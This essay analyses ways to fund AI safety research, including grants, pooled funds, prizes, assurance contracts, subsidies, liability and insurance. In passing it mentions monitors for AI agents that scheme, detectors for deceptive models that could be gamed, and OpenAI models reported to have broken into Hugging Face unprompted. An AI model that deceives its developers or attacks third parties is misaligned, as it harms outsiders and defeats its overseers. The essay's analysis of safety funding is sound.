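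Spending on safety is far below 1% of US GDP, which is about $290 billion a year, or roughly 160 times what donors expect to give in 2026. Developers' safety budgets are unknown, but they can't make up the difference. Even if five companies each spent as much on safety as Anthropic spent on everything in 2025, the total would be about 0.2% of GDP.

A small budget can be worthwhile even if a huge one isn't. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so spending $1.8 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of them all dying by more than about one in two million. Using the inputs from Jones's main case, it would lower that chance by only about one in five million. But his formula doesn't account for which projects donors choose, and a reliable way to detect deception in AI models could reduce the risk by much more than the average grant would.

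## Grants, joint funds, prizes and conditional pledges

A funder can pay researchers to attempt something, pay only for a finished result, or promise to pay only if others do too. None of these arrangements forces developers to contribute, so each relies on money from others or on giving developers a reason to join.

### Public grants

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million ($7.5 million) from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, along with charities and Canadian and Australian public bodies.

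Researchers at 466 institutions sent more than 800 applications to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 of them after expert review. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after receiving reports on agreed milestones. A researcher who does the planned work gets the money even if the idea turns out to be wrong.

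Grants on these terms suit research with large spillovers and no obvious product. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for example, are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. If it works, any developer could use it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also justifies the company's contribution on the grounds that AI companies have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research, and that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

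A grant can't make an unwilling developer use the discovery. It also relies on reviewers to predict which ideas will work, since the institute had to turn down more than 90% of applicants before anyone could know.

Public funding can be unsteady too. In February the AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer. It later said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The fund's total is still just over £27 million. In October the government allocated another £120 million to the institute for AI testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Some of that could pay for new grants, but none of it is earmarked for the Alignment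 Project. It is also hard to recruit specialists for jobs that may end after a year. In Canada, CIFAR, a research institute that helps fund the project, gave four teams $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second.

### Money pooled by developers

The AI Safety Fund comes closer to an agreement among developers to share the cost. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, together with several foundations and Jaan Tallinn. In its second round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. One grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming.

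Some of the fund's money has gone into tests that every developer needs. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes its support for the Virology Capabilities Test, which helps show whether a model could assist someone with dangerous work on viruses. Four companies can use the same good test, so they don't each have to pay experts to write one.

The AI Safety Fund is very small. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still gives its size as more than $10 million, the amount it started with. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent about $10 million on computing every five hours. The page says the fund's remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The fund also had to change managers when its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

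Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a separate joint fund of up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences, a British government research agency and others, for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. Those agents will come from many companies, so any one company could easily regard the resulting accidents as someone else's responsibility.

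Even a much larger fund would provide less than the public needs. In the invented example of five developers, a perfect joint fund would raise spending from $100 million to $500 million, still $4 billion short of the best total for society. Foundations and governments should be included in a joint fund because they can represent some of the people outside the industry.

### Prizes and purchase promises

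The funder bears the loss if research paid for by a grant fails, while researchers competing for a prize bear it themselves. The prize's sponsor names a result and a sum, and pays whoever achieves the result first. This helps a sponsor that knows what it wants but not who can produce it. A team with a 20% chance of winning $10 million might spend up to $2 million trying, but only if it can raise that money first, and several teams may spend money on the same idea.

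An advance market commitment is a promise to buy or subsidise a product that doesn't exist yet. It addresses a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose a company spends $200 million developing a vaccine for poor countries, and each dose then costs $2 to make. Once the company has spent the money, a buyer can offer $2.50 a dose, and the company will accept because a profit of 50 cents a dose is better than nothing. On 100 million doses it earns only $50 million and never recovers its investment, so a company that expects this won't develop the vaccine.

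Donors can solve the problem by promising, before development starts, to add $3 to the price of each of the first 100 million doses. The company would then earn $350 million on those doses, enough to cover the $200 million. In return, it agrees to cap the price so that poor countries can afford the vaccine. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) analyse this bargain formally and find that the best terms depend heavily on how close the product is to completion.

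In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, according to NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would probably have received a vaccine without the pledge. Two of the three vaccines were already in late-stage development when the donors made it, so the case is better evidence that such a pledge gets a nearly finished product made and delivered than that it leads to a new invention.

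A small company selling safety tools could face the same hold-up problem. If it spent years building a detector for deceptive models, its only customers might be a few developers, who could bargain the price down or copy the idea. A promise from governments to buy the detector would remove that risk.

The hard part is writing the test that triggers payment. Suppose a sponsor offers $50 million for a detector that catches 95% of deceptive models and wrongly flags at most 1% of honest ones. The sponsor needs test models it knows are deceptive, so it trains 50 to deceive. An entrant may then build a detector that recognises the traces left by that training. It could catch 48 of the 50 and win, yet miss nearly every model that had become deceptive by accident.

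The sponsor could keep its test models secret and have several teams make them by different methods. That would stop the crudest tricks, but it wouldn't show that accidental deception looks like deception planted deliberately. The vaccine donors could check results more easily, because researchers can count infections or measure antibodies in ordinary patients. The donors also paid only for doses that countries wanted. A similar rule for AI, paying for each developer that adopts a tool, would be a weaker check, because a developer could install a free but useless detector without noticing that it didn't work.

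Prizes are more promising for software flaws, since anyone can check a repair by running the program again. In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA awarded $4 million to the winner of a contest between AI systems that find and fix flaws. The finalists' systems found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 61%.

For a question with no such test, a sponsor has to rely on judges. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ideas about how to make an AI system report what it actually knows. Entrants had to propose a method that survived the counterexamples the centre already had, but they didn't have to show that it worked. The centre gave its main prizes to 32 of 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in all. The prizes bought new ideas cheaply, but nobody could have used the same rules to award $50 million for a solution.

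The British budget in October included £15 million for an AI Challenge Prize, but the prize will focus first on healthcare, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

### Pledges that bind only if others pledge

People who would benefit from a public good may refuse to pay for it because they hope others will, or because they fear others won't and their money will be wasted on a project that never gets finished. The economist Alex Tabarrok points out that this fear can stop a project even among people who would never knowingly free-ride.

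An assurance contract removes that fear, because nobody pays unless enough people pledge. Suppose ten banks would each gain $100,000 from a public test of how well chatbots protect account details, and the test would cost $800,000 to build. (The proportions come from an example by Tabarrok, quoted in Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*.) Each bank pledges to pay $80,000 only if all ten sign. If they do, each comes out $20,000 ahead.

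No bank can free-ride here, since a refusal cancels the project. But the contract can still fail, because a bank that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing, and won't sign if doing so takes a lawyer's time. If all ten banks expect a refusal, none will sign, and their expectation will prove correct.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) adds a payment for failure. If the target is missed, the organiser pays the promised $5,000 to every bank that signed.

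| | The other nine all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract: sign | Gain $20,000 | $0 |
| Ordinary contract: refuse | $0 | $0 |
| With the payment for failure: sign | Gain $20,000 | Gain $5,000 |
| With the payment for failure: refuse | $0 | $0 |

Signing is now a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for a bank whatever it expects the others to do. All ten banks therefore sign, and the organiser never has to pay the $5,000. The organiser could charge each bank up to just under $100,000 and keep the difference as profit, though competition between organisers would push the price back towards $80,000.

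The argument is strongest when every signature is necessary. If nine were enough, a bank that was sure the other nine would sign would prefer to stay out and use the test for free. The project should still succeed in theory, because whenever it is one signature short, some bank would gain by signing.

The larger difficulty is that the organiser has to know how much people value the project. Tabarrok also studies a case in which these values are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. In a large group, an organiser who sets the terms to maximise profit then succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing to produce.

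His profit formula is more discouraging for public goods that benefit millions. With 100 people, the organiser can expect to collect about 4% of what the project is worth to them, after paying for failures. With 10,000 people, it is about 0.4%. Someone who knows the project might go ahead anyway pays only because their pledge could be the deciding one, which is very unlikely in a large group. The contract therefore suits a small group, such as ten banks, much better than the general public.

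Laboratory tests with small groups have been encouraging. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put people in groups of ten and gave each a private value for a project, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. The group had two minutes to pledge a total of 300. In some campaigns, people who pledged during the first minute would get a bonus of 20% of their pledge if the campaign failed. The bonuses raised the success rate by more than 50% compared with campaigns without them. Without bonuses, campaigns that started slowly usually fell far short of the target, which suggests people were waiting to see whether others would cooperate.

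The value of the extra successes also covered the bonuses paid for failures. But the projects were easy cases, since each was worth about 600 to the group and cost 300, and everyone knew it would deliver what it promised. Tabarrok concludes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the experiments show the mechanism works. Nobody has shown that it works for research whose value is in doubt.

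An assurance contract might help AI developers because they are a small group. The five in the example would all be better off if each pledged $100 million on condition that the others did too. But if one refused, the other four would still do better by contributing $400 million between them than by abandoning the fund. A developer that expected this would refuse and let the others pay, unless the contract prevented them from going ahead without it. If one developer cared only a tenth as much about safety as the others, the larger fund would be worth just $16 million to it, so it wouldn't pledge $100 million. Under an all-or-nothing rule, its refusal would cancel the whole fund, so the others would have to ask it for less.

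A developer can also pledge to slow down if its rivals do, as Demis Hassabis suggested he might. Such a pledge addresses the race between developers, which no research fund does. But paying companies that pledged a bonus if the agreement failed would work badly. If everyone knew that one company would never agree to pause, the others could safely pledge, collect the bonus and carry on as before.

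### Matching many small gifts

Assurance contracts need somebody to choose the project first. Under quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, people give what they like to the projects they like, and a sponsor tops up each one according to a formula. If person i gives cᵢ, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The sponsor pays the difference between this total and what people gave. The same $100 in gifts can therefore attract very different sums.

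| Gifts | Project receives | Sponsor adds |
|---|---|---|
| One person gives $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Four people give $25 each | $400 | $300 |
| 100 people give $1 each | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The rule favours broad support because free-riding most affects projects that help many people. Each of the 100 donors would normally ignore the benefits to the other 99 when deciding whether to give another dollar. Under the formula, a small extra gift from one donor increases the project's funding by 100 times the gift, which exactly offsets the ignored benefits.

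The formula would also bring total funding for the five developers' case to $500 million. Each developer would give $20 million, the same as when acting alone, and the sponsor would add $400 million. So quadratic funding sets the sponsor's contribution, provided that people give honestly and the sponsor can afford it, but it doesn't get more money from developers. In the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok similarly says that quadratic funding is good for discovering which public goods people want but needs outside money, while his own contracts work when people already know what they want and only need to contribute.

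The main weakness of quadratic funding is collusion. One person with $100 and 100 fake accounts can turn the $100 into $10,000. Checking identities prevents that, but real people can also coordinate. Suppose ten researchers each have a project and $10. If each backs only their own, the sponsor adds nothing. If they all agree to give $1 to every project, each project receives $100, and the sponsor pays out $900 without any new evidence that the work is useful. AI safety researchers are a fairly small community, and many would back one another's projects out of friendship without any plan to cheat.

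The method could still suit open tools such as Petri, since researchers who use a tool every week know whether it helps them. It's a poor way to choose between abstract theories of alignment because few people can judge them. The biggest AI safety funders rely on expert staff instead.

### Paying for results afterwards

A retroactive funder waits to see which work proved useful, then pays whoever did it. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, has funded open-source software this way since 2021. Unlike a prize, the payment doesn't depend on a test written in advance. A retroactive funder could have paid for Petri after seeing that the UK's AI Security Institute was relying on it, even if nobody had offered a prize for such a tool.

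Researchers need money before they have results, so retroactive funding depends on investors who will buy a share of the later reward. If a project has a 10% chance of earning $1 million from a retroactive funder, an investor might put in up to $100,000. The investor has to trust that in three years the funder will still exist, have money and care about the same problem. There is a real risk that it won't, because some safety donors' wealth closely follows the price of AI shares.

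Retroactive funding also rewards projects that risk harming other people. Suppose publishing a way to break AI safeguards has a 10% chance of leading to a $1 million improvement and a 10% chance of causing $5 million in harm. On average, publishing does a net $400,000 of harm. But an investor gets a share of the reward if it helps and usually pays nothing if it hurts, so the investor still wants to fund it. A grant-maker who reviewed the plan beforehand could decline to fund it.

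The funder may also pay for work that would have happened anyway. Anthropic built Petri and gave it away without any promise of a reward, so a later payment would have been a gift unless it encouraged the company to build another tool like it.

### Whether outside money replaces developers' own

If developers care only about how much safety research gets done in total, they may respond to outside money by spending less themselves, which economists call crowding out. In the five-developer example, if a government gives $50 million to safety research, the developers cut their own spending from $100 million to $50 million and the total stays at $100 million. A $100 million grant cuts their spending to zero, again without changing the total. Each public dollar beyond that adds a dollar to the total, but the government is then funding all of the research.

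In a 1993 laboratory experiment, James Andreoni taxed participants and put the money into a shared fund to which they could also contribute voluntarily. In theory, they should have cut their own contributions by the full amount of the tax, but they cut them by only about 70% of that amount.

Studies of company research are even more reassuring, though they disagree about how far public money replaces private spending. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 results in 2000 and found that it did so in about a third of them. Scott Wallsten found one of the worst cases that year in a US programme for small technology firms, where grants seemed to displace the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. By contrast, Sabrina Howell (2017) compared applicants just above and below the cut-off for early-stage grants from the US Department of Energy, and found that a grant roughly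 doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Christos Dimos and Geoff Pugh analysed 52 studies in 2016 and rejected the idea that subsidies fully replace private spending, but found little sign that subsidies led firms to spend much more of their own money.

These studies mostly measured grants to firms for technology they hoped to sell. A company has good reason to keep paying for such research because it wants its own patents and products. It has less reason to keep paying for safety research that anyone may use, so grants could crowd out more of its spending there. But the Alignment Project pays largely for mathematics and theory that developers do little of themselves. A university's discovery might even lead developers to spend more, since somebody has to test it on their most advanced models.

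When OpenAI made its grant, it said it was continuing its own alignment research, and its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said the grant complements that work (Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*). That may well be true, but outsiders can't check because developers don't publish their safety budgets. The British institute's other main scheme, the Challenge Fund, asks for research that wouldn't happen without its money (AI Security Institute's *Grants*). Applicants have an obvious incentive to say this about their own projects. The rule also covers only the applicant's project, so a developer could still cut its safety budget because of someone else's grant.

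More funding may also fail to produce more research if there aren't enough researchers. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that a large part of American government research spending went into higher pay for existing scientists, and that studies ignoring this could overstate the spending's effect by 30% to 50%. A new safety fund that hires people away from developers' safety teams would have a similar problem, though higher pay should attract more people into the field over time.

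A funder can reduce crowding out by paying a share of what developers spend instead of a fixed sum. If the government paid half the cost of safety research in the five-developer example, each developer would keep spending until v/S fell to 50 cents, and the total would rise to $200 million. The government would pay $100 million of that, and the developers would still pay $100 million themselves. If the government gave the same amount as a fixed grant, the total would stay at $100 million. But a government can match safety spending only if it can tell which spending is for safety, and developers would have a strong incentive to label as much of their budget as possible as safety work.

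## Taxes, subsidies, spending floors, liability and insurance

When the government paid half the cost of safety research in the five-developer example, total research rose from $100 million to $200 million. That was still far short of the $4.5 billion that would be best for everyone. A larger subsidy could close the gap. If the government pays a share s of every dollar, a developer keeps spending until its gain from the next dollar falls to the part it pays itself:

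v/S = 1 − s, so S = v/(1 − s)

If v is $100 million, S reaches $4.5 billion with a subsidy of about 98%. If the five developers acted jointly, S would be 5v/(1 − s), and a subsidy of about 89% would be enough.

When developers act alone, a subsidy doesn't raise their own spending. They pay $100 million between them whether the subsidy is 50% or 98%, and at 98% the government pays the other $4.4 billion. In the example, the extra research is worth about $15 billion to the public, far more than the government pays. But at such high rates, a small error in the subsidy changes the amount of research a lot. A 97% subsidy would produce $3.3 billion of research and a 99% subsidy $10 billion, and no government knows v or e well enough to choose between them.

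### What a subsidy would pay for

A company that pays 2 cents of each dollar has little reason to watch its costs. Paying a researcher $2 million instead of $1 million would cost it only $20,000 more.

A bigger subsidy also strengthens the incentive to relabel product work as safety research. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that AI companies already invest heavily in stopping their models from making things up, because unreliable models are hard to sell for important work. That effort also makes the models safer. If a developer spends $200 million a year on it anyway, a 98% subsidy would pay it $196 million without producing any new research. Proposals to reward AI safety through the tax system, such as Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2024), have to solve the same problem.

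Refusing to pay for anything that improves the product would exclude some very useful safety work. Government officials would also have to judge thousands of projects while knowing less about them than the developers do. Paying only for research that the developer publishes might work better. Companies guard whatever gives them an edge over rivals, so few would label their product research as safety work if they then had to publish it. This condition wouldn't suit findings that help attackers, such as a list of ways around a filter.

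### Requiring a fixed share

A law could make developers, instead of taxpayers, pay for safety work. In 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A government could make that share a legal minimum for developers.

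OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, according to Trout, so a minimum of one third would have come to at least about $1.7 billion. The minimum would also discourage other research a little, because each extra $2 a company spent on making its models more capable would require another $1 on safety. This would work much like a 50% tax whose proceeds the company spends itself. Because every developer would face the same rule, none would have to fear that its rivals were saving money by spending less on safety.

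Companies would still have a reason to relabel other work as safety. A company with a $1 billion budget might spend $50 million on safety alone and $200 million on work that improves both safety and the product. It would need to spend another $83 million to reach a third if both kinds count, or $283 million if only the first does. The definition would therefore matter at least as much as the percentage. Including "ethical use" widens the category further.

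A fixed share also doesn't vary with how dangerous the work is. If the five developers had research budgets of $3 billion each, a third would be $5 billion in total, slightly more than the best total in the example. With budgets of $300 million each, the same rule would produce $500 million. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be given higher priority, but that doesn't establish whether the right share is 10% or 50%.

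The rule also wouldn't ensure that the research was useful. A developer could meet it by running expensive tests that it expected to pass, and five developers could each pay for the same experiment without telling the others. In Gan's model, raising the safety share reduced the danger much less than slowing the race did.

### Taxing harm when people disagree about it

A corrective tax on harm avoids the labelling problem, because a developer that has to pay for the damage its models do gains by reducing it, whether or not it labels the work as safety.

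Suppose an AI product is worth u = $60 to each user, but each user's activity causes an expected h = 0.01 cents of harm to each of N = 1 million people, perhaps by making fraud easier. The expected harm per user is Nh = $100, which exceeds the $60 benefit, so society would be better off without the product. The developer will still release it, because it can charge each user up to $60 and bears almost none of the harm. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would not release the product.

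That works only if the developer agrees with the estimate. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study what happens when the developer disagrees. A developer that thinks the harm will be only $20 per user expects to pay a $20 tax, so a tax collected after the harm occurs won't stop it. Charging $100 per user in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop it.

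A tax is harder to set for an AI product that is worth testing on a limited number of people but should not yet be released widely. A test reveals more about the risk but also exposes outsiders to some of it. Optimistic developers expect the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so they want larger tests than pessimistic developers do. Suppose the regulator thinks 10,000 users would be about right. A tax per user that brings an optimist down from 50,000 users to 10,000 might leave a pessimist testing on only 2,000. The regulator would need a different tax for each developer, but it doesn't know what they believe. If it asked, they would all claim to be pessimists, because pessimists would pay less.

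The regulator can solve this by capping the test at 10,000 people. Without a tax, even a pessimistic developer wants to test on at least that many, because it ignores most of the harm to others. The cap therefore gives every developer the right size of test. The regulator then reviews the results and either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. If the risk seems low from the start, the regulator skips the test. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this two-stage rule produces the best outcome in their model. They compare the test to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos through Project Glasswing.

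"Best" here means best by the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will keep a useful product off the market. Under an after-the-fact tax, the developer could instead act on its own estimate and bear the financial risk. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that such taxes do well when developers know much more than regulators and disagree with them only slightly.

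The rule rewards safety work that would show up in the test. It gives a developer less reason to fix a fault that 10,000 users are unlikely to reveal, such as a model's willingness to deceive its developer in rare situations. It also applies only once a product reaches users, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before reaching users.

A charge on developers, unlike a testing rule, raises money that could pay for shared safety work. A framework that Rep. Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026 would require AI companies to have federal charters. The companies' fees would fund an authority that manages government testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

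### Making computing more expensive

Governments can count computing power more easily than they can measure harm, so they might tax that instead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether more expensive computing would make a race between developers safer. Each developer in their model divides its computing between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ), with these results:

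performance: p = B · Xₚ^β

safety: s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or 90%. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of work improves with more computing. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes disaster less likely if, and only if,

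θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a tax leads each developer to halve the computing it uses for both performance and safety. Performance falls by about 29%. If θ is 2, the weaker system is so much easier to control that the odds of safety rise from 9 to about 12.7, even though the developer uses half as much computing on safety. The chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90% to nearly 93%. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety work outweighs the easier control, and the chance falls to about 88%.

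The condition is useful mainly as a warning, because Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ and note that far less research exists on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does. Exempting safety work from the tax would remove the danger in theory, but it would give developers another reason to relabel other work as safety work.

In the model, subsidising a favoured developer can also backfire. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety. To get this benefit, a government would have to come close to creating a monopoly. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes things worse.

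### Making developers pay for damage

Liability resembles a tax charged after the harm occurs, except that the victims receive the money and a court sets the amount. It can give developers a reason to add safeguards that customers won't pay for. In an earlier example, a safeguard cost $6 a month per customer, was worth $2 to the customer and spared other people $15 in harm. If those people could sue for the full $15, the developer would gain $17 by spending $6, with $15 coming from avoided damages and $2 from the customer.

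If victims could recover only a quarter of their losses, the developer would leave the safeguard out and gain $5.75 by doing so. Many victims of AI would recover nothing. For example, someone who loses money to a fraudster may never learn that a model wrote the messages, let alone which one. Liability therefore works best for harms that are large, sudden and easy to trace.

Congress is considering several ways to strengthen liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Rep. Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. The draft SAFE AI Act goes further in one respect, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, since no customer had asked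 for it. The provision fits less well when a criminal uses a model to attack someone, because the model then does what its user intended.

The SAFE AI Act also provides for civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A penalty for breaking a safety rule can deter a careless developer even when no victim could win a lawsuit. But the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

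A developer might use its contracts to shift the cost to deploying firms. Under the AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, courts could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably restrict a developer's liability. A deploying firm could also ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

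Bankruptcy also limits how much liability can encourage spending on safety. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and each year runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $200 billion in damage. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an average of $1 billion a year in harm, but it would save the developer only $100 million a year, because it can't lose more than it has. If the safeguard cost $300 million a year, the developer wouldn't buy it.

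Trout thought a $20 billion claim was very unlikely to bankrupt the giant listed technology companies but could plausibly bankrupt many of the startups. The startups have since grown much larger. Anthropic, worth about $60 billion in his figures, has since sought a $2 trillion valuation. Even so, an accident that frightened customers away from AI could destroy much of the startups' value just as victims filed claims.

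Trout doesn't consider bankruptcy the main problem. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. A company racing for a huge market may worry far more about falling behind this year than about a rare lawsuit.

Liability also leaves developers with a reason to rely on one another's research. Suppose each of the five developers had to pay for all the public harm its own models did, and each caused a fifth of the total. The next dollar of research would bring each developer (v + e/5)/S, and total research would rise from $100 million to $900 million. That is only a fifth of the best amount, because each developer ignores what its research saves the other four.

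### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on technology in 2025, has proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits in exchange for meeting safety standards. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a forum post that quotes his paper at length, describes the plan. A government commission would license private bodies to write the standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and one that met one body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

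Ball compares AI developers to phone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used a telephone. The liability protection he proposes wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose model escaped from a test and attacked somebody. OpenAI would therefore remain liable for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Ball's plan would limit the liability of developers that join and meet its standards, which gives them a financial reason to pay for safety work that their customers never see. Suppose lawsuits over misuse would cost a developer $50 million a year on average, and meeting the standards would cost $30 million. The developer would save $20 million a year by joining. But if victims could seldom win and the lawsuits would cost only $10 million, it would stay out. The plan therefore attracts developers only where they already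 face enough liability to make joining worthwhile.

Protection from lawsuits also removes the reason to do more than the standard requires. If an additional safeguard cost $5 million and would prevent $20 million in harm from misuse, a developer exposed to lawsuits would have reason to buy it, and a certified one wouldn't. How much certified developers do for safety then depends on the standards. Ball wants several bodies to compete at writing them, because he expects private organisations to keep up with the technology better than a government agency would. Developers might choose the most lenient body. As a remedy, he would let the government revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every company that body had certified.

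The forum post suggests making the standards bodies put up capital they could lose, and recommends keeping developers liable for large losses. Ball mentions $500 million as a possible limit on the liability protection, while the post suggests two or three times the median of America's largest jury awards, or roughly $50 million to $70 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection, as the backstop for other safety duties.

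### Required insurance

Insurance replaces a small chance of a very large loss with a regular premium. If a developer runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that costs $20 billion, an insurer has to charge it at least $200 million a year to break even. If better safeguards cut the risk to 0.5%, the premium can fall to $100 million. The developer then benefits from its safety work through lower premiums every year, even if the accident never happens.

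Trout argues that insurance could also make developers pay jointly for research. He wants the law to require them to buy cover from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by the companies it covers). If that insurer pays for a better way to detect deceptive models, it saves money on every policy, so it keeps the benefit that would have gone to rivals if a single developer had paid.

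The five-developer example shows why this would work best alongside liability.

| Liability for harm to the public | Research if developers act alone | Research if one insurer acts for all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $500 million |
| A quarter of the harm | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| All of the harm | $900 million | $4.5 billion |

Liability gives developers a stake in other people's safety, and the common insurer stops them from relying on one another. The bottom right figure is a best case because it assumes the policy covers every loss and the insurer spends exactly what is best for its members.

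Car insurers in the United States provide some support for the idea. They fund a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes and develops safer technology. A few large insurers could agree to fund this work far more easily than millions of drivers could. But Trout calls such cooperation the exception. Insurers have also underpriced risks to win business, encouraged box-ticking and helped customers hide information.

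He therefore sets several conditions. The requirement should cover catastrophic harm to outsiders, because customers already punish many ordinary product faults. It should apply to a few major developers and steer them towards one insurer, which wouldn't have to cut its standards to win their business. It should ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they don't require anyone outside the company to check its work. Trout also prefers laws that make developers pay without proof of fault, which leaves less room for legal manoeuvring.

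For insurance to reward careful developers, its price has to reflect each developer's own risk. US schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charge nearly flat rates, which give the insured little reward for being careful. Insurance can even weaken a developer's reason to prevent a loss, because the insurer will cover most of it. Insurers respond by making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting their operations and refusing to pay those who break the rules.

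All of this requires the insurer to recognise good safety work. It would have better access than the public and its own money at stake, but no long record of AI disasters for setting premiums. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. A mutual owned by developers might also set lenient standards, though its members would be paying for one another's accidents.

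No insurance policy would help with the very worst outcomes. An insurer that covers $20 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $30 billion or $30 trillion, and nobody would be left to claim after human extinction. Trout writes that public grants remain essential for exploratory safety research. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is in the AI insurance business, although it didn't fund his research.

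### The case against compulsion

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A premium of $200 million a year would not bankrupt Anthropic, whose computing and infrastructure bill was running at about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Delays are a more serious concern, because a testing rule that held back a good model for months could cost its developer billions of dollars and deprive customers of something valuable.

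Some of these costs are transfers rather than losses to society. Liability moves a loss from the victim to the company that caused it, and a government can return the proceeds of a tax to the public. If a company couldn't survive paying for the harm it did, society might be better off without its product, unless customers gained much more from the product than they paid. But Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Han and co-authors in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development could both reduce risk, but only the taxes could suppress too much innovation.

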